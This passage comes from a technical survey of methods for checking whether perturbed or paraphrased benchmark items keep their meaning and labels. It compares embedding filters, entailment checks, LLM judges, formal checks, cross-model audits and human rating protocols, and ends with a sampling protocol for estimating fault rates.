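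Text embeddings have the same problem. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline with this paraphrase, which people had rated 0.96 out of 1 for similarity, and with a negated version. Eight of nine embedding models gave the negated version the higher cosine similarity, and the ninth gave a tie. These are five of the nine:

| Embedding model | Similarity to the paraphrase | Similarity to the negated version |
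|---|---|---|
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With the first four models, any threshold low enough to accept the paraphrase also accepts the negation. Raising the threshold, as Morris and colleagues did for synonyms, rejects the paraphrase before it rejects the negation.

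Cao then used a program to negate sentences from a large collection of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. Among pairs that people had rated above 0.8, the embeddings placed a sentence closer to its negation than to its paraphrase in about 23% of cases, averaged over the models. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the figure was 52%. As a remedy, Cao gives more weight to the parts of the vector that best separate paraphrases from negations. This improved negation detection, but Cao recommends it only for tasks where negation matters, because other tasks depend more on the topic.

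*Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) used a language model to write pairs of sentences that should differ only by a negation. The example in its prompt changes "adored" to "not adored", but it also changes an artist's "captivating" performances to "underwhelming" ones, which gives an embedding model a second clue that the sentences differ in meaning.

Antonyms can also pass a similarity filter. *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (Lei, Cao and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from CLARE, an attack that filters its edits by embedding similarity. A restaurant reviewer had complained that the quality of the food had "plummeted", and CLARE changed the word to "soared".

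### RedundantQA

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, built the question set RedundantQA to separate similar wording from similar content. Each reference question comes with two paraphrases and two look-alikes that are meant to have different answers. For "What process converts glucose into energy in cells?", one paraphrase is "Which process produces ATP from sugar molecules?" and one look-alike is "What process stores glucose in cells?"

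They wrote a few examples by hand, and Gemini 2.0 Flash generated 100 sets in each of four subjects. Gemini then checked which questions shared an answer, and expert annotators reviewed the results, which left 255 of the 400 sets. The table shows the share of paraphrases and look-alikes that each method identified as matches for the reference question. An ideal method would score 100% on paraphrases and 0% on look-alikes.

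| Method | Paraphrases matched | Look-alikes matched |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of word pairs | 4.5% | 53.7% |
| BERTScore | 12.4% | 60.3% |
| Embeddings, gte-Qwen2-7B | 26.9% | 33.5% |
| Embeddings, MiniLM | 54.1% | 21.1% |
| Predictive similarity | 77.7% | 2.1% |

BERTScore is a learned similarity score that pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, using vectors that depend on context. It did slightly worse than word overlap at rejecting look-alikes. MiniLM did better than the much larger gte-Qwen2-7B, so a larger embedding model isn't necessarily a better filter.

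Predictive similarity, which Uzunoğlu and colleagues introduced, compares how a language model responds to the two questions. If p and q are the model's averaged probabilities for the next piece of text in its two answers, the similarity is

S = exp(−(τ/2) [D(p‖q) + D(q‖p)]),

where D measures how far one distribution is from another and τ sets the scale. It works well for sorting questions, but it would be a circular filter for a robustness test that uses the same model. A fragile model responds differently to a valid paraphrase, so the filter would discard the very variants that reveal the weakness.

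One of the printed look-alikes also fails the set's own condition. The reference question asks how increased government spending affects aggregate demand, and the look-alike asks how it affects government debt. The answer to both is "Increases it". This pair should pass a label check but fail a check on meaning.

### Entailment in both directions

An entailment classifier can detect some changes that similarity scores miss. *Same Question, Different Answers* uses one called BART-large-MNLI on its paraphrases. The classifier estimates the probability that the original entails the paraphrase, and vice versa. The program keeps the paraphrase only if both probabilities reach 0.75.

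Checking entailment in each direction detects a different fault. The original "Anna has 12 coins and Ben has 4 fewer" entails the paraphrase "Anna has 12 coins", but the paraphrase doesn't entail the original because it omits Ben's coins. A paraphrase that adds that the coins are silver still entails the original, but the original doesn't entail the paraphrase. A negation of the original should fail the check in both directions.

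This check has several blind spots, even apart from the classifier's mistakes:

- **Questions.** "How many coins does Ben have?" is neither true nor false, so the definition of entailment doesn't apply to it. The classifier still returns a probability, but what that number means is unclear.
- **Harmless changes of fact.** "Anna has 12 coins" and "Maria has 12 coins" don't entail each other, so the filter should reject a change of name that leaves the answer at 8.
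- **Statements that are always true.** "7 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are both true in every possible situation, so by definition each entails the other. Even a perfect entailment checker would accept one theorem as a paraphrase of the other.

### Checking the class of a phrase

Lei and colleagues designed PLAT, a program that attacks text classifiers by replacing whole phrases. Its filter checks whether the label still holds, rather than how similar the new text is to the original. To train the filter, they fine-tuned a masked language model on labelled texts, each with its class written at the front. The model can then estimate how well a new phrase would fit in a negative review and in a positive one.

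For a new phrase b and original label y, the filter calculates

R(b) = L(b | y) / max L(b | y′),

where L is the likelihood of the phrase in its sentence and the maximum covers every other label y′. It keeps the phrase if R is at least 1. Suppose the model gives "soared" a likelihood of 0.001 in a negative review and 0.01 in a positive one. R is then 0.1, and the filter rejects the word. If "somewhat plummeted" has likelihoods of 0.006 and 0.002, R is 3 and the phrase passes.

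People checked 100 successful attacks on restaurant reviews from each of three programs. They judged that PLAT had kept the sentiment in 77.1% of cases, compared with 49.8% for CLARE and 53.5% for MAYA, both of which use embedding filters. Each program kept the meaning in fewer than 40% of cases. For example, PLAT changed "Excellent food at this out of the way place" to "I had nothing but fun at this out of the way place". The review is still positive, but that sentence no longer praises the food.

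This comparison doesn't isolate the filter, because the programs also generate their edits differently. To test the filter alone, Lei and colleagues trained classifiers on PLAT's altered reviews with the old labels, then measured their accuracy on ordinary reviews. Accuracy was 88.8% with the filter and 87.3% without it. That small difference suggests the filter removed some wrong labels, but doesn't show how many.

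The method needs many labelled examples of each class, so it suits sentiment or news topics but not the coin question. It also tends to reject phrases that are typical of another class even when they leave the label unchanged. These phrases are good tests of whether a classifier relies on individual words.

### What an LLM judge is asked

The wording of a judge's prompt determines whether the judge tests the meaning or the label. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, the judge answers only YES or NO to whether two questions have the same intent, carry the same assumptions and can replace each other. Uzunoğlu and colleagues asked Gemini only whether two questions have the same answer.

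For the coin question with Anna changed to Maria, the first prompt should produce NO and the second YES. The second prompt is closer to what a robustness test needs, but the judge has to solve both the original and the altered question to answer it reliably. If it can't, it may base its answer on how similar the questions look.

Judges can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two annotators applied the judge's criteria to 150 examples. On whether the meaning was the same, Cohen's κ was 0.68 and 0.64 between the judge and each annotator, and 0.63 between the two annotators. The annotators disagreed with each other often enough that matching their agreement is only a modest achievement.

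The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was also one of the models under test. The study checked for bias by comparing how closely the judge agreed with people on its own outputs and on another model's, and found little difference. But that comparison covers judgements about hallucinations, not about whether a variant kept its meaning.

Older language models were more lenient judges than people. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), ChatGPT and an earlier OpenAI model rated news titles that TextFooler, PWWS and BAE had altered. Both rated the altered titles lower than the originals but higher than people did, so a judge like this can rank texts sensibly and still accept too many bad ones.

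### When the writer is also the judge

*Same Question, Different Answers* used GPT-4.1-mini both to write paraphrases and to judge them, so errors in interpreting a question may recur when the paraphrase is judged. The entailment filter provides a second check, but a weaker one when the texts are questions.

Five annotators checked about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the pipeline on 92.4% of pairs from GSM8K, 94.6% from MATH-500, 96.9% from SimpleQA and 98.0% from TruthfulQA. The study presents these figures as evidence about the paraphrases it kept, so they don't show how many good ones the filters rejected.

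With an error rate of 7.6% on GSM8K and an average of 8.44 paraphrases per question, about 49% of questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase if faults were independent. This could badly distort the share of questions that a model solves in every wording. A majority vote over the paraphrases is much safer, because one or two faulty ones rarely change it.

The researchers then recomputed their GSM8K results with stricter filters that required a second judge, either GPT-5.4-mini or GPT-5, to agree. Agreement with people rose to about 97.7%. The table shows how often a model's result on the original wording differed from its majority result across the wordings.

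| | GPT-4.1-mini alone | With GPT-5.4-mini | With GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases per question | 8.44 | 4.37 | 7.30 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 17.70% | 19.15% | 18.78% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 13.68% | 12.62% | 13.10% |
| GPT-4o | 2.88% | 2.69% | 2.08% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09% | 2.67% | 1.98% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.66% | 2.18% | 1.35% |

The stricter filter barely changed the weaker models' rates, so the study's conclusion that its findings don't depend on how strict the filter is holds for those models. But with GPT-5 as the second judge, the rate fell by about a third for GPT-4.1 and by half for GPT-4.1-mini. Faulty paraphrases may therefore have caused much of the small instability first measured in the strongest models, though the stricter filter may also have removed some valid paraphrases that were hard.

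As second judges, GPT-5 rejected about 14% of the paraphrases that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted, while GPT-5.4-mini rejected about 48%. People had accepted 92.4% of these paraphrases, so more than four-fifths of those GPT-5.4-mini rejected were probably valid. A stricter judge can therefore shrink a test set without greatly reducing its share of invalid items.

### Exact checks

When a question has a formal version, a program can compare the answers exactly. The simplest method is to recompute the answer. The original coin question becomes 12 − 4 = 8 and the faulty paraphrase becomes 12 + 4 = 16, so the label has changed. Computer algebra software such as SymPy can also confirm, for example, that 2(x + 3) = 10 and x + 3 = 5 have the same solution. For theorems, an evaluator can use Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

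These checks are exact only for the formal version, and someone still has to translate the English correctly. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) examined rewritten word problems from the benchmark MathCheck. In one problem, Alex weighs 2 less than 4 times as much as Grace, who weighs 125, so the answer is 498. The rewrite gives Alex's weight as "twice as much less 2 than twice the doubled weight of Grace". Thomas and Thomas read this as 2 × (2 × (2 × 125)) − 2 = 998. Lean can prove that 998 is not 498, but it can't show that their reading of the garbled sentence is right.

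Another rewrite changes "four times as old as" to "four times more than". Thomas and Thomas take the new phrase to mean five times, and Lean confirms that 5b ≠ 4b when b is positive. But many English speakers use the two phrases interchangeably, and a proof cannot establish what the new phrase means in ordinary usage.

Formal conventions can also differ from ordinary ones. Mathlib, a library of mathematics written in Lean, defines the square root of a negative number as 0, so "the square root of any real number is nonnegative" is true in Mathlib. A student who has learned that −1 has no real square root could reasonably object. Exact checks therefore work best for templates and other items that start from a formula, because their English only has to match one known calculation.

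### FormInv

FormInv tests whether models still recognise a theorem as true after it is reworded. Its full set contains 103 theorems from Mathlib and 657 paraphrases by GPT-4o. Lean has checked the original theorems but not the paraphrases. Thomas and Thomas checked those using computer algebra, templates and human review, along with 18 Lean proofs of representative cases.

The paraphrases belong to eight families. The failure rates below are averages for four models on a smaller set of 50 theorems, and the examples for synonyms, quantifiers and mathematical register are invented.

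| Family | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms and surface wording | "equals" → "is the same as" | 5.3% |
| Quantifiers | "every number" → "any number" | 4.0% |
| Active and passive | "n divides 0" → "0 is divisible by n" | 5.2% |
| Notation | "n mod n" → "n % n" | 4.0% |
| Connectives | "if and only if" → "exactly when" | 22.2% |
| Order of comparison | √x ≥ 0 → 0 ≤ √x | 8.3% |
| Unpacked definitions | "prime" → "has exactly two positive divisors" | 8.7% |
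| Mathematical register | "is even" → "is congruent to 0 modulo 2" | 7.3% |

Many paraphrases in the connective family, which looks by far the hardest, were wrong. Two annotators examined 15 of the family's paraphrases and found that 7 asserted a false "if and only if". With so few items, the true share could be from about 25% to 70%. Thomas and Thomas estimate that the failure rate would be about 11% without the faulty items. Both rates rest on very little data. The percentages and totals imply that the smaller set had only nine connective paraphrases and that each model failed two.

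GPT-4o made three main kinds of error, although its prompt told it to preserve the exact logical content:

- **False "if and only if".** If a divides both m and n, it divides m + n. The paraphrase says that "a number divides the sum of two numbers exactly when it divides each." But 2 divides 1 + 1 without dividing 1.
- **Reversed passives.** The original theorem says that 0 divides n only when n is 0. The paraphrase is about a number being "divided by zero", which is a different and undefined operation.
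- **Missing context.** The square of a number's absolute value equals the square of the number. This is true for real numbers but not for complex ones, since |i|² = 1 and i² = −1. The paraphrase doesn't say which numbers it means.

### Using models' failures to find bad variants

Thomas and Thomas detect such errors by comparing several models' answers. Their audit flags a variant if at least six of nine models, or three of four, answer the original correctly but fail the variant. They call this "cross-model unanimity", although it requires only a large majority. They reason that capable models answer the variant as written, so if its label is wrong, most of them will be marked wrong together. Opoku and Banahene's clustering test uses shared failures in a similar way.

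The audit flagged all seven faulty connective paraphrases. In a separate test, Thomas and Thomas wrote correct and incorrect paraphrases of ten statements from university mathematics. The audit flagged all eight errors that changed the truth value and none of the correct paraphrases. It missed an incorrect paraphrase of a false statement because the paraphrase was also false, so the old label still matched.

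This blind spot matters when the only labels are "true" and "false". A program might turn one true theorem into a different, much easier one, and most models would pass both. The label would still be correct, but the item would no longer test the original theorem. When the answer is a number, a changed problem is less likely to have the same answer by coincidence.

On known errors, models gave the correct answer to the faulty paraphrase about 87.5% of the time. If nine models did so independently, at least six would be right 98.2% of the time, which is enough for the audit to catch the error. The calculation requires the models' mistakes to be independent, although Thomas and Thomas say that the figure holds even when models make the same mistakes.

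### Four flags and a new ranking

Thomas and Thomas then applied the audit to MathCheck's 129 pairs of original and rewritten problems. The audit used four models and flagged four rewrites (3.1%). Removing those rewrites changed the models' ranking. The table gives the number of pairs in which each model solved both versions, calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | All 129 pairs | Without the four flagged pairs |
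|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 123 (1st) | 123 (1st) |
| GPT-4o | 122 (2nd) | 119 (4th) |
| Claude Haiku | 121 (3rd) | 121 (2nd) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 120 (4th) | 120 (3rd) |

GPT-4o fell two places because it had matched the old labels on three of the four flagged rewrites, while the other models had failed all four. Thomas and Thomas conclude that the faulty items had inflated its score. But the scores of models next to each other in the ranking differ by one pair before the removal and by at most two after it, so almost any small change to the benchmark could reorder them.

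The removal also puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage by design. With four models, the audit can flag an item that only one model solved, and deleting the item removes that model's advantage. This is fair if the rewrite changed the correct answer, because a model that matches an outdated label deserves no credit, but if the rewrite is valid and hard, the model loses credit for a correct answer.

At least one of the four items may be correctly labeled but hard. The original problem has an activity lasting 0.5 hours a day for 7 days, and its answer is 35. The rewrite changes 0.5 hours to 30 minutes. All four models multiplied 10 × 30 × 7 and answered 2,100 without converting the minutes to hours. If the rewrite still asks for hours, 35 is correct and the models made a mistake. If it names no unit, 2,100 minutes is also a good answer and the item is ambiguous.

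Chance alone is unlikely to produce four flags. If each model independently failed 7% of valid rewrites, three or more would fail the same rewrite about 0.13% of the time, so 129 pairs would produce 0.17 false flags on average. But models often share weaknesses (the missed conversion may be an example), which makes false flags more common.

Thomas and Thomas also read 40 of the pairs by hand and found four faulty rewrites that the audit missed, including the ones about Alex's weight and "four times more". The audit missed them because the models still gave the old answers. The models may have inferred what the garbled text was meant to say, or memorized the original problem. The audit therefore can't detect a changed answer when most models still give the old one.

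Thomas and Thomas also use the audit to clean their data before measuring how fragile each model is. On 43 theorems that every model recognised in the original form, they counted how often a model failed at least one unflagged paraphrase. The rate ranged from 4.7% for DeepSeek V3 to 41.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Repeated sampling showed that most of Haiku's failures were consistent, not random. But the cleaning also removes any valid paraphrase that six of the nine models fail, so these figures can understate weaknesses the models share.

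It is therefore safer to have someone read a flagged item than to delete it automatically. An audit costs less than $10, so an evaluator can run one on every new set of variants and have people read only the flagged items and a random sample of the rest.

| Check | Error it can catch | Error it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance or word overlap | Wholesale rewriting | An added "not" | Almost nothing |
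| Embeddings or BERTScore | A change of topic | Negations, antonyms, look-alike questions | One pass through a small model per text |
| Two-way entailment | Lost or added information | A different theorem that is also true; faults in questions | Two passes through a small model per pair |
| Class-conditional filter | A phrase typical of another class | A changed fact that leaves the class alone | A labelled collection and fine-tuning |
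| LLM judge | Changed conditions or intent | Misreadings it shares with the writer | One model call per variant and judge |
| Recomputation, algebra or proof | Any change in the formal answer | A wrong translation from English | A formal version of every item |
| Cross-model audit | A new answer that most models notice | An unchanged truth value; edits that models ignore | Answers from several models, under $10 in FormInv |

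## How people check perturbed items, and what they find

Researchers usually measure an automatic check's error rate by comparing its results with human judgements. Those judgements depend on what the raters see, what question they answer and how the researchers combine their answers, so two careful studies of the same edits can report very different validity rates.

### What to ask the rater

Raters can answer the variant without seeing the original, compare the two versions, or say whether the old answer is still correct. For the coin question, these methods treat a harmless change of name and the faulty paraphrase as follows:

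| Question for the rater | Anna becomes Maria | "Anna has 12 coins, 4 fewer than Ben" | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many coins does Ben have? | 8, so the label is kept | 16, so the label has changed | The rater's own mistakes look like changed labels |
| Do the two versions mean the same? | No | No | It rejects harmless changes |
| Is 8 still the correct answer? | Yes | No | A hurried rater may agree without working it out |

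Having people answer an item afresh tests its label most directly, but when their answer differs from the official one, someone has to decide whether the item or the person's answer is at fault. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents, did this for 22 questions where people's answers didn't match the official ones. Two adjudicators worked out each answer from the evidence before looking at the official one. They attributed 19 of the mismatches to mistakes by the people answering and three to ambiguous questions, and found no wrong official answers.

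Annotators also agree more on some questions than on others. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), they agreed almost perfectly on whether a paraphrase had kept the original meaning (Fleiss' κ = 0.92), but less well on whether the model had made the kind of change requested (0.68).

### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran nine word-replacement attacks on classifiers that sort film and service reviews into positive and negative. They showed 378 adults a selection of the altered reviews that fooled the classifiers, and asked for both new labels and judgements of meaning. They recruited about half of the participants through a crowdsourcing site and the rest through university networks and social media.

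Each participant first labelled ten texts one at a time, five altered and five unaltered, and said whether a computer had altered each one. The unaltered texts were never the sources of the altered ones, so nobody could compare two versions of the same text. Participants later saw four other altered texts beside their originals and rated whether each had kept the original's meaning, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

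| Attack | Given the original label | Suspected of being altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
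| All altered texts | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.78% | 21.43% | – |

Readers disagreed with the dataset's label on 28% of the altered texts, but they also disagreed on 11% of the unaltered texts, perhaps because a review was ambiguous, the label was wrong or the reader was careless. The edits therefore account for the difference between the two groups, 16.9 percentage points.

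Even this difference isn't the share of changed labels. Suppose a share q of the variants now have the opposite label, and readers are as accurate on variants as on unaltered texts. They then give the old label to 88.78% of the valid variants and, by mistake, to 11.22% of the invalid ones:

0.8878(1 − q) + 0.1122q = 0.7186.

This gives q ≈ 22%. If the faulty variants were instead so garbled that participants guessed, their answers would match the old label half the time, and q would be about 44%. The results can't distinguish these cases because participants had to choose positive or negative; an "unsure" option would have helped.

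The baseline matters for naturalness too, because readers also suspected more than a fifth of the unaltered texts.

Kuleshov's attack shows that a method can preserve labels without preserving meaning. Its label score was close to that of unaltered texts, but its average meaning rating was only 2.09, near "somehow" on the rating scale. For example, an edit can change the complaint in a negative review while the review stays negative.

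Showing readers the original text can also change which attack looks worse. Readers who saw only the variant found grammar errors in 53.8% of CLARE's texts and 23.7% of BERT-Attack's. When they saw both versions and judged whether the edit had added errors, they said it had in 16.4% of CLARE's texts and 55.4% of BERT-Attack's. The two comparisons used different texts and slightly different questions, but the reversal is a good reason not to compare rates from isolated texts with rates from pairs.

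### Sentiment and abuse in TCAB

In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) checked many more variants, 5,581 in all. Their benchmark contains about 1.5 million successful attacks, made by twelve methods against three classifiers on each of six datasets. They randomly chose up to 30 variants for each combination of method, classifier and dataset (15 for the long IMDB reviews). Five crowd workers rated each variant from 1 to 5 for positive sentiment or toxicity, and the researchers used the median rating to decide whether the label had stayed the same.

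Overall, 67.6% of the variants kept their labels. The rate ranged from 80.7% to 81.3% across the three abuse datasets and from 48.3% to 52.4% across the three sentiment datasets. These rates are not corrected for disagreement about unaltered texts.

Differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. A comment can stay toxic if just one insult remains, whereas the sentiment of a short review may depend on a single word. For example, one attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic".

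The result also depends on how middling ratings are treated. For a two-way label, Asthana and colleagues counted a median of 3 as a lost label. If five workers rated a toxic comment 2, 3, 3, 5 and 5, its label would count as lost, although only one of them leaned towards "not toxic". Using the average rating, 3.6, would have kept the label. Under the median rule, workers who clicked at random would preserve a two-way label only 32% of the time, so a preservation rate near 50% doesn't mean that they were guessing.

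The overall figure also underweights the sentiment datasets, which supplied most of the attacks. Weighting each dataset by its number of successful attacks lowers the estimate from 67.6% to about 57%.

In *RECON*, the majority judgement matched the official answer for 173 of 200 questions, contradicted it for eight and was unsure for 19. The match rate is 86.5% if unsure judgements count as failures and 95.6% if they are left out. Evaluators should report all three counts, because an unclear item needs different treatment from one whose answer has changed.

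### How Adversarial GLUE lost 90% of its variants

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used people to filter a benchmark, not just to estimate its error rate. The researchers applied attacks to five tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests, and concluded that around 90% of the alterations either changed the meaning or misled human annotators. The 90% figure overstates what people found, because programs removed most of the variants before people saw them.

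One program dropped variants that fooled the model under attack but did not also fool two other models. Another program dropped variants in which more than 15% of the words had changed. Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining variant. To qualify, workers had to label at least 85% of 20 unaltered training items correctly. A variant was kept if at least four of the five workers gave it the same label and that label matched the original.

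The table gives averages for the five word-level attacks. SST-2 is about sentiment, MNLI and RTE are about entailment, QNLI is about whether a sentence answers a question, and QQP is about whether two questions are duplicates.

| Task | Removed by programs | Fewer than four workers agreed | Workers agreed on a new label | Kept | Kept, as a share of those people judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 77.6% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 10.4% | 47% |
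| MNLI | 80.8% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 5.6% | 29% |
| RTE | 77.4% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 9.5% | 42% |
| QNLI | 82.1% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 30% |
| QQP | 84.7% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 32% |

Roughly 90% of the variants were unusable for this benchmark, but that isn't the share with a wrong label. It includes variants that failed to fool a second model, which may be valid. People rejected between 53% and 71% of the variants they saw, a very high rate.

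The four-vote rule also rejects some valid items. On unaltered MNLI items, qualified workers were right 80.4% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, at least four out of five would be right on only about 75% of items, so the rule would discard about a quarter of a set in which every item was valid. Discarding valid items can be reasonable when the goal is a clean benchmark, but it makes the survival rate a poor estimate of the validity rate.

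Adding raters helps less than this calculation suggests, because people tend to get the same items wrong. A majority vote on unaltered items was right between 85% and 95% of the time. On all five tasks, a majority vote of three equally accurate raters with independent errors would have been right more often.

### No standard settings

Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, point out that there are no "standard settings" for measuring how often labels survive. The rates depend on the instructions, the raters' strictness, the use of crowdsourcing and the dataset, among other things. Results for TextFooler on short English reviews vary widely:

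| Study | Raters | Condition for keeping the label | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Two native speakers | Same human label for both versions | 92% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | 378 readers, with individual answers pooled | Reader's label matches the dataset's | 86% |
| *Adversarial GLUE* | Five trained crowd workers per text | At least four choose the old label | 37% |

The last figure covers only variants that reached the workers. The stricter vote can't account for most of the difference, because about 91% of ordinary SST-2 reviews should pass it, by the same calculation as for MNLI. Selection probably contributes, because if three models misclassify a text, it is more likely that its sentiment has really changed. The table leaves out Morris and colleagues' low ratings for the same attack, which were for meaning.

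In Roth and colleagues' own small check, three co-authors compared variants of 41 financial news sentences with the originals, without knowing which method had produced each variant. They judged by majority vote that the team's attack had kept the sentiment in 59% of cases and a competing attack in 50%. One original sentence said that a company would cut up to ten jobs, and a variant said that it would "benefit from reducing ten jobs", which an investor could reasonably read as better news.

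They argue that the most important requirement is to apply the same evaluation to every method. With a large enough sample, that is enough to rank attacks fairly. But an evaluator who wants to know how much of a model's accuracy drop is false also needs the validity rate itself.

### What agreement statistics measure

When raters accept nearly everything, much of their agreement may be due to chance, as with the specialists in palliative care. Cohen's κ corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement p_o with p_e, the agreement expected if each rater kept the same overall acceptance rate but chose items at random:

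κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here are two invented sets of 100 variants. In both, the raters disagree about four items, and each accepts two that the other rejects.

| | Nearly all variants pass | Half the variants pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters accept | 96 | 48 |
| Both raters reject | 0 | 48 |
| Only one rater accepts | 4 | 4 |
| Observed agreement, p_o | 96% | 96% |
| Agreement expected by chance, p_e | 96.08% | 50% |
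| κ | −0.02 | 0.92 |

In the first set, each rater accepts 98% of the variants, so chance agreement is 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.9608. The raters never rejected the same item, so there is no evidence that they can recognise a fault, but the low κ doesn't mean the variants are bad. If the evaluator adds 20 variants known to be faulty and both raters reject them all, κ rises to 0.89.

*How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?* (2026) found a similar contrast when checking machine-written questions and answers. Agreement on correctness was only moderate (κ = 0.47), although 98.2% of the reference answers were acceptable.

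Filtering can raise κ without making the annotators more consistent. Two annotators checked 200 items for *TWIST* (2026), a benchmark for memory in conversations, and their κ was 0.565. After a review removed 39 items, almost all of one type, κ on the rest was 0.851. The remaining items were cleaner, but κ was bound to rise once most of the disagreements were removed. It is better to publish κ from before the filtering, along with the number of items removed.

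### Agreement with a pipeline

*Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of rewordings of each question that a model answers correctly. It calls the distribution of these shares an accessibility profile. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, and GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and a two-way entailment filter checked them.

Five annotators divided 1,072 pairs of wordings among themselves and judged whether the two in each pair "ask the exact same thing". Their verdicts matched the pipeline's on 96.9% of the 460 pairs from SimpleQA, 98.0% of the 232 from TruthfulQA and 97.7% of the 380 from GSM8K. Faghih and colleagues state that these figures don't measure agreement among annotators. Only one person judged each pair, so a mismatch could come from a faulty paraphrase or a careless reader.

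The annotators checked only rewordings that the pipeline had kept, so an annotator who answered "yes" every time would have appeared to agree perfectly. Including some rejected rewordings would have tested the annotators' attention and shown whether the pipeline discards good paraphrases. The percentages for SimpleQA and TruthfulQA are identical to those in *Same Question, Different Answers*, which has the same first author. The two studies may therefore share annotations, so it isn't safe to treat them as independent confirmation.

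If 2.3% of paraphrases are faulty, about 13% of questions with six independent paraphrases would have at least one faulty wording. The median model in the study gave mixed results across wordings on 19.7% of the GSM8K questions. Faulty paraphrases could explain some of these mixed results, particularly for strong models.

### How many variants to check

Suppose people check 100 randomly chosen variants and find no faults. If the true fault rate is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

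q = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 2.95%.

If raters check n variants and find no faults, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is roughly 3/n, or 3% for 100 variants. Finding one fault in 100 raises the bound to about 4.7%. These bounds hold only if raters notice every fault. If they notice only 80% of faults, finding none in 100 variants is compatible with a fault rate of up to 3.7%.

A 3% fault rate could lower a robust model's measured accuracy by 2.7 points from 90%, according to the false-drop formula. To keep the possible false drop below one point, the evaluator would need to check about 270 variants and find no faults.

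A single random sample can also miss one bad type of edit. Suppose a test uses ten types equally often, 20% of the variants of one type are faulty, and all other variants are valid. The overall fault rate is 2%, and a random sample of 100 would contain no faults about 13% of the time. Yet a robust model with 90% accuracy would appear to lose 18 points of accuracy on the bad type. Checking 30 variants of each type would almost certainly reveal the problem.

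In *TWIST*, agreement between the two annotators varied widely by item type. They agreed on 61 of 62 items of one type and 62 of 64 of another, but on only 36 of 74 items in which a new statement was supposed to contradict an old one. The overall agreement of 79.5% is well below the rate for the first two types and well above the rate for the third.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) checked their edits by type. They counted an edit as valid if it left the expected answer unchanged and removed no information that the question needed. An LLM judge checked 100 items for each combination of benchmark and edit. For the riskiest edits, such as typos and deleted function words, three experts also labelled 35 items per combination. Overall, 99.8% of the judged cases kept the information that the question needed.

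That is strong evidence about the average. But even if all 35 items in one combination were valid, the expert check alone would only rule out a fault rate above about 8% for that combination. Claude Opus 4.5's loss on MMLU from typos was smaller than that, at roughly 2%, so confidence in that result has to come partly from the LLM judge or from the other combinations.

### A protocol to follow

1. **Set the tolerance.** Decide how large a false drop would be acceptable, and divide it by the model's expected accuracy to get the highest acceptable fault rate. For one point at 90% accuracy, this is 1.1%.
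2. **Sample by type of edit.** Draw variants at random from those that will actually be in the test, after any search or filter. For each type that will have its own reported result, check about 3 divided by the acceptable fault rate, and more if faults are likely. Thirty per type is enough to find a disastrous rule, but not to confirm a small effect.
3. **Add controls.** Mix in as many unaltered items as variants, plus at least 20 variants with known faults. Don't show a rater two versions of the same item.
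4. **Train the raters.** Use experts if the answer requires specialist knowledge. Otherwise, require crowd workers to pass a test on unaltered items. Don't tell raters which method produced an item, and disclose it if any of them are authors.
5. **Get fresh answers.** Have three raters answer each item without seeing the original or its label. Let them choose "unclear" or "more than one correct answer". Decide before the check begins that two matching answers settle an item and that anything else counts as unresolved.
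6. **Compare the versions.** Have other raters look at the original and the variant together and list any missing, added or changed information. Ask about meaning separately from the label, and only if the claim depends on it.
7. **Investigate mismatches.** Have someone work out the answer before seeing the old label or the raters' votes, then classify the case as a rater's mistake, an ambiguous item or a changed answer. Do the same for unaltered items.
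8. **Report the counts.** For each type of edit, give the numbers kept, changed and unresolved, the results for unaltered items and known faults, the upper bound on the fault rate, and both raw agreement and κ before any filtering. When combining types, weight each by its share of the test.
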